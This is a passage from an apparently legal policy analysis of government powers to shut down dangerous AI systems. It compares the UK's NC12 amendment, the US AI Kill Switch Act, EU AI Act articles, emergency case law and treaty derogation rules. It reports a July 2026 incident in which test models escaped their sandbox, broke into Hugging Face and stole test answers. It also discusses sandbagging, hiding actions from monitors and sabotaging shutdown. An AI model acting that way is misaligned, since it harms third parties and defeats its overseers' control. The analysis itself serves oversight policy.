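Regulators have not settled how to handle curtailment. *Pennsylvania PUC to consider ratemaking, ROE and curtailment* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the state's utility regulator was taking up the issue as demand from data centres grew. In November, the grid operator PJM made a new filing that proposed studying large customers and new power stations together in a single one-year review. Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) reports that other grid operators proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers who bring their own capacity.

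### Networks

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 is the nearest thing in federal law to a power to close networks. It lets the President close radio stations or put them under government control after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril or another national emergency. Franklin Roosevelt invoked the section in December 1941 to let officials do this. The President can apply the section to wires and cables, which carry nearly all of a data centre's traffic, only after proclaiming a state of war or a threat of war involving the United States.

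An AI system that had escaped its developer's control would not obviously meet that condition, unless a hostile state was behind it or the government treated the system's attacks as a threat of war. The Act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services that go with transmission, so a government could argue that it covers internet cables and routers, but it would be harder to argue that it covers the servers on which a model runs. Colgan and colleagues judge the legal powers for forcing a network disconnection to be "ill-suited, untested, or both".

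Britain has a power with a lower threshold. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, the Secretary of State can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network or communications service. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to safety or health, or in the interests of national security. The direction can cover the company's whole business or only particular networks and services.

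A dangerous AI system could plausibly count as a threat to public safety. But the section is aimed at companies that carry communications, and a developer whose model answers questions over someone else's network is probably not one of them. To cut off a model, the minister would have to suspend the data centre's internet provider, or at least its service to that building. Large data centres usually buy connections from several providers, and the minister would need a direction for each.

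### AI services

The EU's AI Act gives officials power over the AI product itself. Article 79 covers systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If the company misses the deadline for correcting the problem, the national authority must take provisional measures to restrict or prohibit the system on its own market, or to withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers systems that customers already have and can include disabling them. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or thirty days if the system falls under one of the Act's bans. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous.

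In an emergency, the EU's general market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, may offer a faster route. They require authorities to withdraw, recall or prohibit a product that presents a serious risk if nothing else would remove that risk.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the main chatbots, to comply with their duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not let officials disable the model themselves.

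Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems did not cover the enforcement chapter, which contains both articles. They apply only to the EU market, so a developer could comply by withdrawing a model from that market while still offering it everywhere else.

Data protection authorities acted against chatbots before the AI Act existed. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal ground for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI could not run ChatGPT without processing what users typed, so it blocked the service in Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to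 object to the use of their data for training. Blocking a location is much easier than sorting users by nationality, which Anthropic would have had to do in 2026.

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante found the answer wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. An authority has much less leverage over a company that has no office in the country and denies that the law covers it. The authority may need app stores or internet providers to help enforce such an order.

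The legal ground in both cases was privacy, so a model that helped people build weapons would not be subject to such orders if its developer handled personal data lawfully. The Garante can act quickly because the General Data Protection Regulation allows temporary bans on processing, some under an urgent procedure with its own time limit.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia's communications ministry relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator had already warned that making or sending such images could be an offence under the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998. It imposed the block after finding that the company, in its replies to two formal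 notices, relied mainly on users to report abuse.

Indonesia and Malaysia could block xAI's model without the company's cooperation because domestic internet providers could carry out the block. The model kept running abroad, and users could still reach it through a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Malaysia lifted its block within two weeks and Indonesia within about three, after xAI promised stronger safeguards.

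## Powers proposed in the United Kingdom and the United States

Legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States have drafted powers specifically for stopping AI systems. The British proposal began as a backbench amendment to a cybersecurity bill. In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, are sponsoring the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Sobel's amendment

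The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025. It updates rules from 2018 that require operators of energy, health, transport, water and digital services to protect their computer systems, and extends those rules to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment that would add "last-resort powers" over AI. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent signed it. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported it.

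NC12 would have allowed the government to create a shutdown power through regulations, but would not have required it to. Under the text in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), regulations "may confer" on the Secretary of State a power to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys.

If the regulations existed, a minister could act on reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of computer systems, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. Shutdown is the only direction the clause names, so a minister who thought throttling would be enough would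 have no express power to order it.

An AI system counts as "used or deployed" under the clause only when a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use it. The minister therefore could not invoke the clause against a very dangerous model trained in a British data centre before its release. The text does not support the argument of ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reported by Computer Weekly, that the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. The clause does require ministers to report to Parliament every six months on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of systems that could escape human oversight.

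The minister would have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days of giving a direction, explaining the reasons for it, and would also have to try to arrange a debate in each House. The clause does not provide for a vote, so the direction would stand regardless of the debate.

The regulations would also have to require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply with such a direction, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause does not specify who decides whether those measures are good enough.

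Failing to meet these requirements would be a criminal offence, though NC12 sets no penalty. Under subsection (6), if ministers reasonably believe that an operator is committing, has committed or may be about to commit the offence, they or someone they designate could close the premises, turn off systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. They would then have to give the operator written notice with reasons and tell it of its right to apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

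These protections apply to the enforcement powers in subsection (6), but not expressly to the shutdown direction in subsection (1). If an operator held all its drills and switched off its servers as soon as the minister told it to, nothing in the clause would entitle it to written reasons or to the High Court procedure. An operator that skipped the drills and then faced enforcement by officials would get both. The operator that complied could still seek judicial review, the ordinary way to challenge a minister's decision in England, and the regulations might fill the gap. Computer Weekly describes the clause as giving data centres as much notice as possible so that they can go to court, but the text requires notice only of action that officials have already taken.

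### The Lords version and the government's refusal

The Commons debated NC12 alongside many other amendments on 16 June, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, cited the four-day-old US order against Anthropic to warn that a foreign decision could derail the government's digital plans. The Bill passed the Commons that day without Sobel's clause and reached the Lords on 17 June, as the list of stages in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) shows.

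Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron then tabled a revised version, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). The revised version covers any AI system "deployed on a substantial scale" and places the duties to prepare on AI providers as well as data centre operators. This closes a gap in NC12, which covered data centres but not the companies that control the models. It also adds penalties of up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

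Adding the new penalties as subsection (6) moved the enforcement powers to subsection (7), but in the list of 21 August the duty to give notice still refers to subsection (6). Read literally, the duty would no longer apply to any action a minister takes. The High Court provision has the same error. A judge would probably read past such an obvious mistake, but an operator should not need a judge to resolve it.

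Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing mainly that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model were developed or still available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

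This objection is convincing for a model that runs abroad, because criminals with foreign accounts could use it to attack a British electricity company whether or not people in Britain could reach it. It is much less convincing for an agent attacking from servers in Britain, or for a faulty model that British hospitals have built into their systems. In those cases a domestic order could stop at least some of the harm, even if copies kept running in other countries.

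Ministers preferred to improve their knowledge of AI incidents. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan added that it was considering how the Bill could protect better against loss of control, for example through the reporting of near misses. Narayan listed containing the risks as one aim of a response but did not propose a power to order a system to be shut down.

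A week later the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

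The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes the Bill at that point as a set of duties to report incidents and inform customers, and mentions no shutdown power.

Part 4 of the Bill allows ministers to give regulated companies directions in the interests of national security. A future minister might try to use it to make a data centre switch off a dangerous AI system. Sobel's clause would have made clear whether Parliament meant to allow that. It would also have added the report, the drills and the conditions for restarting.

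### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026) gives two recent events as reasons for the bill: an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic.

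The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the technology to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

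The duties would therefore not apply to a start-up with a powerful model and few customers, or to a developer that had not yet released anything. If a large company already sells one covered model, the duties probably extend to another that it keeps for internal use, because they apply to a covered technology "of such covered entity", but the wording is unclear.

The department would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment requiring these companies to be able to block users and stop their systems. Lieu's office also lists throttling as a required ability, but the bill only requires officials to consider mandating it. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

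The emergency power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the department's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes mass deaths or heavy losses, as well as cases where a system sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A jailbreak that outside researchers found before anyone had used it to do harm does not clearly fit any of these, so officials might still have needed export law in June.

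The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and may include any of the actions the company must be able to carry out. That wording probably allows throttling too. The company would then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check this by audit, inspection or other technical review. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, and could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

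Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. There are no prison terms. The US House of Representatives text also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of its discovery. That is reasonable for a late report, but the exception covers the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose off switch failed during an incident could therefore argue that it had 30 days to repair it.

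ControlAI supports this bill too, along with several other American groups concerned with AI policy. Lieu's office cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut their systems down. The poll is weaker evidence of whether voters want the government to decide when to use that ability. The House normally refers a bill of this kind to a committee before any vote.

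### How the drafts differ

| | NC12 | Lords version | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of State | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Who must prepare | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and large-scale AI providers | Large companies that offer costly models |
| What the order may require | Shutdown | Shutdown | Any proportionate action, up to shutdown |
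| Report to legislators | Within seven days | Within seven days | Required, with no deadline |
| Conditions for restart | Incident report and preventive measures | Incident report and preventive measures | None |
| Maximum penalty | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine or both | $20 million a day |
| End date for the order | None | None | None |

The American bill would be better suited to a fault in one model, because it applies to the company that can turn off that model alone and allows measures short of a shutdown. Under NC12, a British minister could direct the shutdown of a single AI system, but the duties to prepare would fall on the data centre. NC12 has no express proportionality requirement to steer the minister towards the narrower order, although general public law and human rights law would still apply.

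NC12 would reach smaller companies than the American bill because it has no revenue threshold. A start-up whose model had helped to disable a hospital network could face a shutdown in Britain but would be exempt under the American bill. The British drafts also do more to prepare for an order, since the American bill requires the technical ability to stop a system but no drills.

None of the three proposals gives customers any say. The American bill requires the company to tell them about the order where practicable. It also requires officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the general rules, but does not expressly require this when they issue an order. Neither British version requires the minister to find out who else depends on a data centre before closing it. Only the British drafts provide for compensation, which the High Court may order in enforcement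 cases.

For users outside the United States, the country that issues an order matters more than any of this, because a British order would mostly affect Britain, whereas an American one could again reach users everywhere. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the Lords proposal but told ITPro that it solved only half the problem, because dependence on foreign suppliers already gives other governments a kill switch over British systems. Boost has a commercial interest in this argument, since Civo sells a domestic alternative, but a British law could not have restored access to Fable 5 while the American order was in force.

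## What counts as an emergency

No court has decided how serious an AI incident must be before a government may use emergency powers. But judges have decided whether terrorism, a military coup and a truckers' protest were serious enough, and they applied much the same criteria each time.

### The European definition

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". The European Court of Human Rights first defined that phrase in *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The case concerned Gerard Lawless, whom the Irish government suspected of belonging to the Irish Republican Army and held without trial for about five months in 1957.

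In Lawless v. Ireland (1961), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Ireland faced a public emergency. A secret army was operating from Irish territory and attacking targets in Northern Ireland, and its violence had been growing since the autumn of 1956. The ordinary courts could not contain it, partly because the group frightened people and evidence was hard to gather. The government could have sealed the border instead of detaining suspects without trial, but the court thought closing it would have hurt the population even more.

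In the *Greek case* (1969) the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the court, drew four features from this definition:

1. The danger is actual or imminent.
2. Its effects involve the whole nation.
3. It threatens the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It is exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions the Convention allows for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

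Army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967 and defended their suspension of rights by pointing to strikes, street disorder and the threat of a communist takeover. Most members of the European Commission of Human Rights found no evidence that a takeover was imminent that April or that the police could not have handled the disorder.

In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), about foreign terrorism suspects whom Britain detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the court held that a state does not have to wait for disaster to strike before acting against an imminent danger. The court has also been flexible about geography, accepting in *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978) that violence concentrated in Northern Ireland was an emergency for the United Kingdom. It has less reason to be flexible about the fourth feature, that ordinary law cannot deal with the danger, because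 a government that can rely on ordinary law does not need exceptional powers.

This definition governs when a European state may suspend rights. A legislature can set a lower threshold for urgent orders that do not suspend rights, as legislatures do for orders about unsafe aircraft.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

The fullest recent test of a statutory threshold comes from Canada, where the government first used the Emergencies Act of 1988 in February 2022. The Act lets the Cabinet proclaim a public order emergency if it believes "on reasonable grounds" that one exists and requires special temporary measures.

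Two definitions limit that power. First, the emergency must arise from a threat to the security of Canada, a term the Act borrows from the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). In this case, that meant the threat or use of serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose. Second, the situation must be a national emergency, which means it is urgent, critical and temporary, seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety, and exceeds the capacity or authority of a province. It must also be something no other Canadian law can deal with effectively.

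From 28 January, hundreds of vehicles blocked the centre of Ottawa in protest at Covid-19 rules, and other protesters blocked several crossings on the US border. On 14 February the Cabinet proclaimed an emergency. It banned gatherings likely to lead to a breach of the peace and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. Banks froze about 257 accounts. The Cabinet revoked the proclamation on 23 February.

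The government's best evidence in the Federal Court of Appeal case *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) came from the border blockade at Coutts, Alberta. Police there had seized 14 firearms and a large supply of ammunition and charged four people with conspiracy to commit murder. Police in Ottawa said the number of protesters had overwhelmed them. The government also pointed to losses in trade with the United States and the risk of new blockades.

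Much of the advice from the government's own officials weighed against the proclamation. CSIS had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. The country's most senior civil servant asked for a second assessment, but the Cabinet acted before it was finished. That official's memorandum to the Prime Minister supported the proclamation but warned that its reading of the definition "may be vulnerable to challenge". The head of the federal police wrote on the day of the proclamation that officers had not yet used all their existing powers. Police had already reopened the busiest blocked crossing, the Ambassador Bridge, and most provinces told the government that they did not need the Act.

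A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court held that it had not, and on 16 January 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal agreed with Mosley.

The appeal judges said a court should check whether the Cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe that the conditions for using the power existed. If it did, the court should largely leave the Cabinet to decide whether to act. The judges relied on the Act's history. Under its predecessor, the War Measures Act, a proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of the emergency it declared, so courts could not question whether the emergency existed. An early draft of the 1988 Act would have let the Cabinet act whenever it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to "reasonable grounds" so that people could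 challenge a proclamation in court.

The Federal Court of Appeal then read the definitions strictly. It held that serious violence against people means at least bodily harm, and that purely economic losses from a blockade are not violence against property. Coutts was the only clear case of a threat of serious violence, and the police had dealt with it under ordinary criminal law.

The judges did not expect ministers to check every statute in the middle of a crisis, or to wait indefinitely for the provinces, before deciding that other laws were inadequate. However, Ottawa had enough legal powers but too few police officers, and the government had not explained at the time why the criminal law would fail. An emergency also does not exceed the provinces' capacity just because it crosses a provincial border, since almost any large protest movement would then qualify.

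The government complains of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Mosley gave this complaint some support when he admitted that a judge sitting with the ministers at the time might have agreed with them, and Rouleau's contrary conclusion suggests that reasonable people could disagree. But a court did not need hindsight to rely on the CSIS assessment, the police chief's message and the provinces' objections, because they all existed when the Cabinet acted.

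The ruling is unusual. Common law courts have tended to defer reflexively when governments declare emergencies, according to *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters. The ruling may also not be final, because on 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups. The docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists the principles for reviewing a proclamation among the issues. Deadlines for written arguments run to May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date.

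### The wording of the two AI triggers

Sobel's clause, NC12, uses "reasonable grounds to believe", the phrase that mattered in Canada. Computer systems must already be compromised, but the catastrophe need only be reasonably likely. Of the two drafts, this one is closer to the European definition because the minister must foresee large-scale harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act requires only a determination that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill does not mention reasonable grounds, which makes it closer to Canada's abandoned early draft, although the Secretary would still have to fit the facts to one of its definitions. Only one kind of covered incident, unintended conduct that causes mass deaths or heavy losses, requires harm. Sabotaging a shutdown, hiding from a monitor and pursuing an unintended goal, which the bill calls loss of control, all count even if they cause no harm.

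Neither draft requires the fourth feature of the *Greek case*, that normal measures be plainly inadequate. NC12 calls its powers "last-resort", but the minister does not have to find that other measures would fail, or even ask the company to act first.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and was running them without its usual filters. The test environment had no direct internet access, only a proxy for installing software packages.

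The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into its systems using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database. They also ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that OpenAI later concluded the behavior behind the breach had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier.

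To be a covered incident under the American bill, this must first have happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, must by definition take place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that everything the models did was part of one structured test. A court would probably reject this, because the exclusion is meant to let developers provoke bad behavior safely, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The bill would be clearer if it excluded only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

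OpenAI would have a better argument about the models' goal. It had told them to solve the test, and they were trying to do so, though by a method nobody intended. The government could reply that stealing the answers was itself an unintended goal, and that the bill's examples of loss of control include altering safety restrictions without permission. That reply is plausible, but a law aimed at this kind of event should not depend on the difference between a goal and a method.

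The bill is also too wide because it allows a shutdown order once an incident has occurred, whether or not any danger remains. By the time OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, Hugging Face had stopped the activity. OpenAI later reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, but the Secretary could still have ordered a shutdown.

NC12 has no exclusion for testing, but it would probably not have applied either. The clause leaves out unreleased models such as the prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol might qualify if it was running in a data centre that the clause covers. Even then, the minister would have to show that this compromise posed a catastrophic risk, and the theft of test answers and code from one company does not obviously threaten essential services or human life. The danger lay in what the models had shown they could do, and NC12 does not let a minister act on that kind of warning.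 Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts thought the incident might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary pause in development.

An exclusion for testing is easier to justify when the tester made the error. In a separate case that OpenAI described, an outside company told models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the target's name matched a real domain. Ordinary liability law can deal with most testing accidents of this kind.

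### A jailbreak with no known harm

If researchers report a jailbreak, as they did with Fable 5 in June, but nobody is known to have used it, NC12 would give the minister no power because no system has been compromised. Under the American bill, officials would have to consider requiring companies to prepare measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, but they could issue an order only after an incident.

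Under the European definition, the question would be whether harm was imminent. That would depend largely on whether the jailbreak gave attackers something they did not already have, so Anthropic's finding that weaker models could find the same flaws would be strong evidence against an emergency. A jailbreak that gave anyone working instructions for a biological weapon would be a different case, but both drafts are too narrow to cover it. Officials would have to wait for the first attack or rely on another law.

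The American trigger could be too broad if a criminal used a jailbreak to commit a small fraud. The model would be pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, which, read literally, is a loss of control, however little money the criminal took.

### A shortage of electricity

Under the American bill, a model that answers questions as its developer intended is not causing a covered incident, however much electricity it uses. This limit is sensible because officials and grid operators already have powers to deal with shortages.

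NC12 is looser. It covers an "operational compromise" of computer systems to which the "use or operation" of an AI system contributed, including by "non-autonomous means". If heavy demand from AI data centres helped to cause a blackout that disabled hospital computers, a minister could argue that NC12 applied. Sobel almost certainly did not intend this. Requiring ministers to show that ordinary law is inadequate would resolve the problem, since they would first have to explain why the grid operator could not reduce the data centres' supply.

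### A model that hides a capability

A model may have dangerous skills but perform badly on tests of them, which researchers call sandbagging. The American bill's trigger for concealment fits this, but its exclusion for structured testing also applies. People are most likely to discover sandbagging in such testing, so the Secretary could not act on the clearest evidence of it.

The trigger is far too broad for everyday AI use. It includes the concealment of an "action", so a coding assistant that deleted the record of a failed command from a monitored log could cause a covered incident. The bill requires the order to be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown over a deleted log entry, but this does not stop the Secretary from using an emergency power where there is no emergency.

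A model that deceives its monitors damages the evidence officials would need to judge how dangerous it is, so by the time they could prove harm, they might have lost the chance to prevent it. This justifies allowing emergency orders before any harm occurs if a model conceals a dangerous capability or if its concealment makes a shutdown unreliable, but not for every false entry in a log.

NC12 has the opposite fault. The minister could use the clause only once there were reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had already helped to compromise something. If testers found that a model widely used in Britain had hidden an ability to disable power stations, that discovery alone would not be enough.

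## Suspending treaty rights in an emergency

A government that shuts down an AI service may interfere with rights it has promised other states it will respect. Many of those promises are in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant), a 1966 UN treaty. Others are in regional treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights, which covers much of Latin America. A government can justify an interference as a limitation at any time, or as a derogation in a grave public emergency.

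The European Convention allows limits on free expression for broad purposes such as public safety, but it allows detention only for a closed list of reasons. Holding a suspect without charge to prevent a future attack is not on the list. In a 2009 case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected Britain's argument that it could go beyond the list by weighing a detainee's liberty against the public's safety. A European government that wants to intern suspects therefore has to derogate from the right to liberty.

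### What the derogation clauses require

| | Covenant, Article 4 | European Convention, Article 15 | American Convention, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Threat to the life of the nation | War or other threat to the life of the nation | War, public danger or other threat to the state's independence or security |
| Whom the state must inform | Other member states, through the UN Secretary-General | Secretary General of the Council of Europe | Other member states, through the Organization of American States |
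| Rights it can never suspend | Life; freedom from torture and slavery; no prison for contractual debt; no retroactive punishment; legal personality; thought, conscience and religion | Life, except in lawful acts of war; freedom from torture and slavery; no punishment without law | Life, humane treatment, freedom from slavery, no retroactive punishment, legal personality, conscience and religion, family, name, children's rights, nationality, political participation, and the court guarantees that protect these |
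| Discrimination | Banned if solely by race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin | Not mentioned | Banned on the same grounds as in the Covenant |

The fullest explanation of the Covenant's clause is *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty. The government must officially proclaim the emergency, following its own constitution. It must then immediately tell the other states in the treaty which provisions it has suspended and why, and notify them again if it extends or ends the measures. Nobody has to approve the derogation beforehand, so these duties need not delay an urgent order.

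A proclamation can be fairly informal. In a 1993 case about Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the Home Secretary's statement to the House of Commons as one.

All three treaties allow only measures that the situation strictly requires. The Human Rights Committee applies this limit to how long the measures last, what area they cover and what they restrict. A state has to justify each measure separately. Proof that an AI system was attacking the electricity grid might justify declaring an emergency, but the government would still have to show why it needed to close a particular data centre.

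When a government derogates from a human rights treaty, the reason it gives other states can later limit what it may do. France told the Council of Europe that it had declared an emergency in 2015 to prevent further terrorist attacks. It then confined a man to his home during a climate summit because he might join in violence there. In *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the government because it had not shown, through a detailed assessment of the man's conduct, that the order served to fight terrorism. The case appears in the Romanian edition of the Court's guide to derogation, *Ghid privind art. 15 din Convenția europeană a drepturilor omului* (2026). By the same reasoning, a government that derogated because of AI attacks on power stations could not use that derogation to close a chatbot that spread rumours about ministers.

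Lawyers also use the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) to interpret the Covenant. The principles are not a treaty, but 31 experts in international law worked on them at a meeting in Sicily in 1984. Under the principles, a derogating measure must address an actual or imminent danger, not a mere "apprehension of potential danger". That would normally rule out derogating over a hidden capability that no one was about to use.

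None of the three lists of rights that a state can never suspend includes freedom of expression, property or the ordinary right to a fair hearing. All three do include the right not to be convicted of an act that was not a crime at the time, so a government could not prosecute a data centre engineer for ignoring a shutdown order unless a law had already made that a crime.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has no derogation clause. The African Commission, which monitors the Charter, concluded in a 1995 case against Chad that states cannot derogate from it even in an emergency. For a state such as Kenya, which has joined both the Charter and the Covenant, derogating from the Covenant would not remove its Charter obligations, because Article 4 of the Covenant does not excuse breaches of a state's other international obligations. Kenya would have to justify an AI shutdown as a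 limitation on Charter rights.

### Who holds the rights

Freedom of expression includes the freedom to seek and receive information, including across borders. In the invented case of Tern, where a minister cut the power to a data centre, the users of Tern's model had that freedom, as did the newspaper's readers. The users' right to receive information does not depend on whether a model's answers are anyone's expression, which is a harder question.

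The first Protocol to the European Convention protects property, as does the American Convention, but the Covenant does not. Servers would count as possessions under the Protocol, and existing contracts might too. The payroll firm could not normally claim for business it hoped to win. Tern and the firm could also demand a fair hearing before a court if the order decided their civil rights.

The hospital's patients have the most serious interest. The Covenant protects life, and a separate UN treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, protects health. If a patient died because the hospital had lost its systems, the family could argue that the minister failed to consider an obvious risk. The right to life also supports the minister's order, because a state has a duty to protect people from a system that is attacking hospitals or power stations.

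Only individuals can claim rights under the Covenant. Tern's owner or users could complain about their own losses, but the company could not. The American Convention also defines a person as a human being. The European Convention lets companies bring cases. In *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021), a newspaper publisher challenged restrictions from a state of emergency that Armenia had declared during protests after an election. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), Armenia's derogation failed because it had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation.

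The translation service in the neighbouring country has a weaker claim, because a state owes these duties mainly to people within its own jurisdiction, and a foreign customer of one of its data centres may not fall within it.

### Whether a state would need to derogate

Even when a government has derogated from a treaty, European judges first ask whether the treaty's ordinary limits on rights justify what it did. They consider the derogation only if those limits do not. A minister's lawyers could test a shutdown in the same sequence.

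The first right to consider would be freedom of expression. The European Convention on Human Rights permits restrictions on it that have a basis in law and are necessary in a democratic society for purposes that include national security, public safety and preventing crime. Stopping a model that someone is using to break into an electricity company serves at least one of these purposes.

Under the Covenant, the lawyers would have to choose their justification more carefully. The Siracusa Principles limit the national security justification to threats of force against the nation's existence, territory or independence, and exclude "merely local or relatively isolated threats to law and order". The Covenant's article on expression does not mention public safety, but it allows restrictions for public order, which the principles define as the rules that ensure the functioning of society. Preventing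 an attack on the electricity supply would fall under public order.

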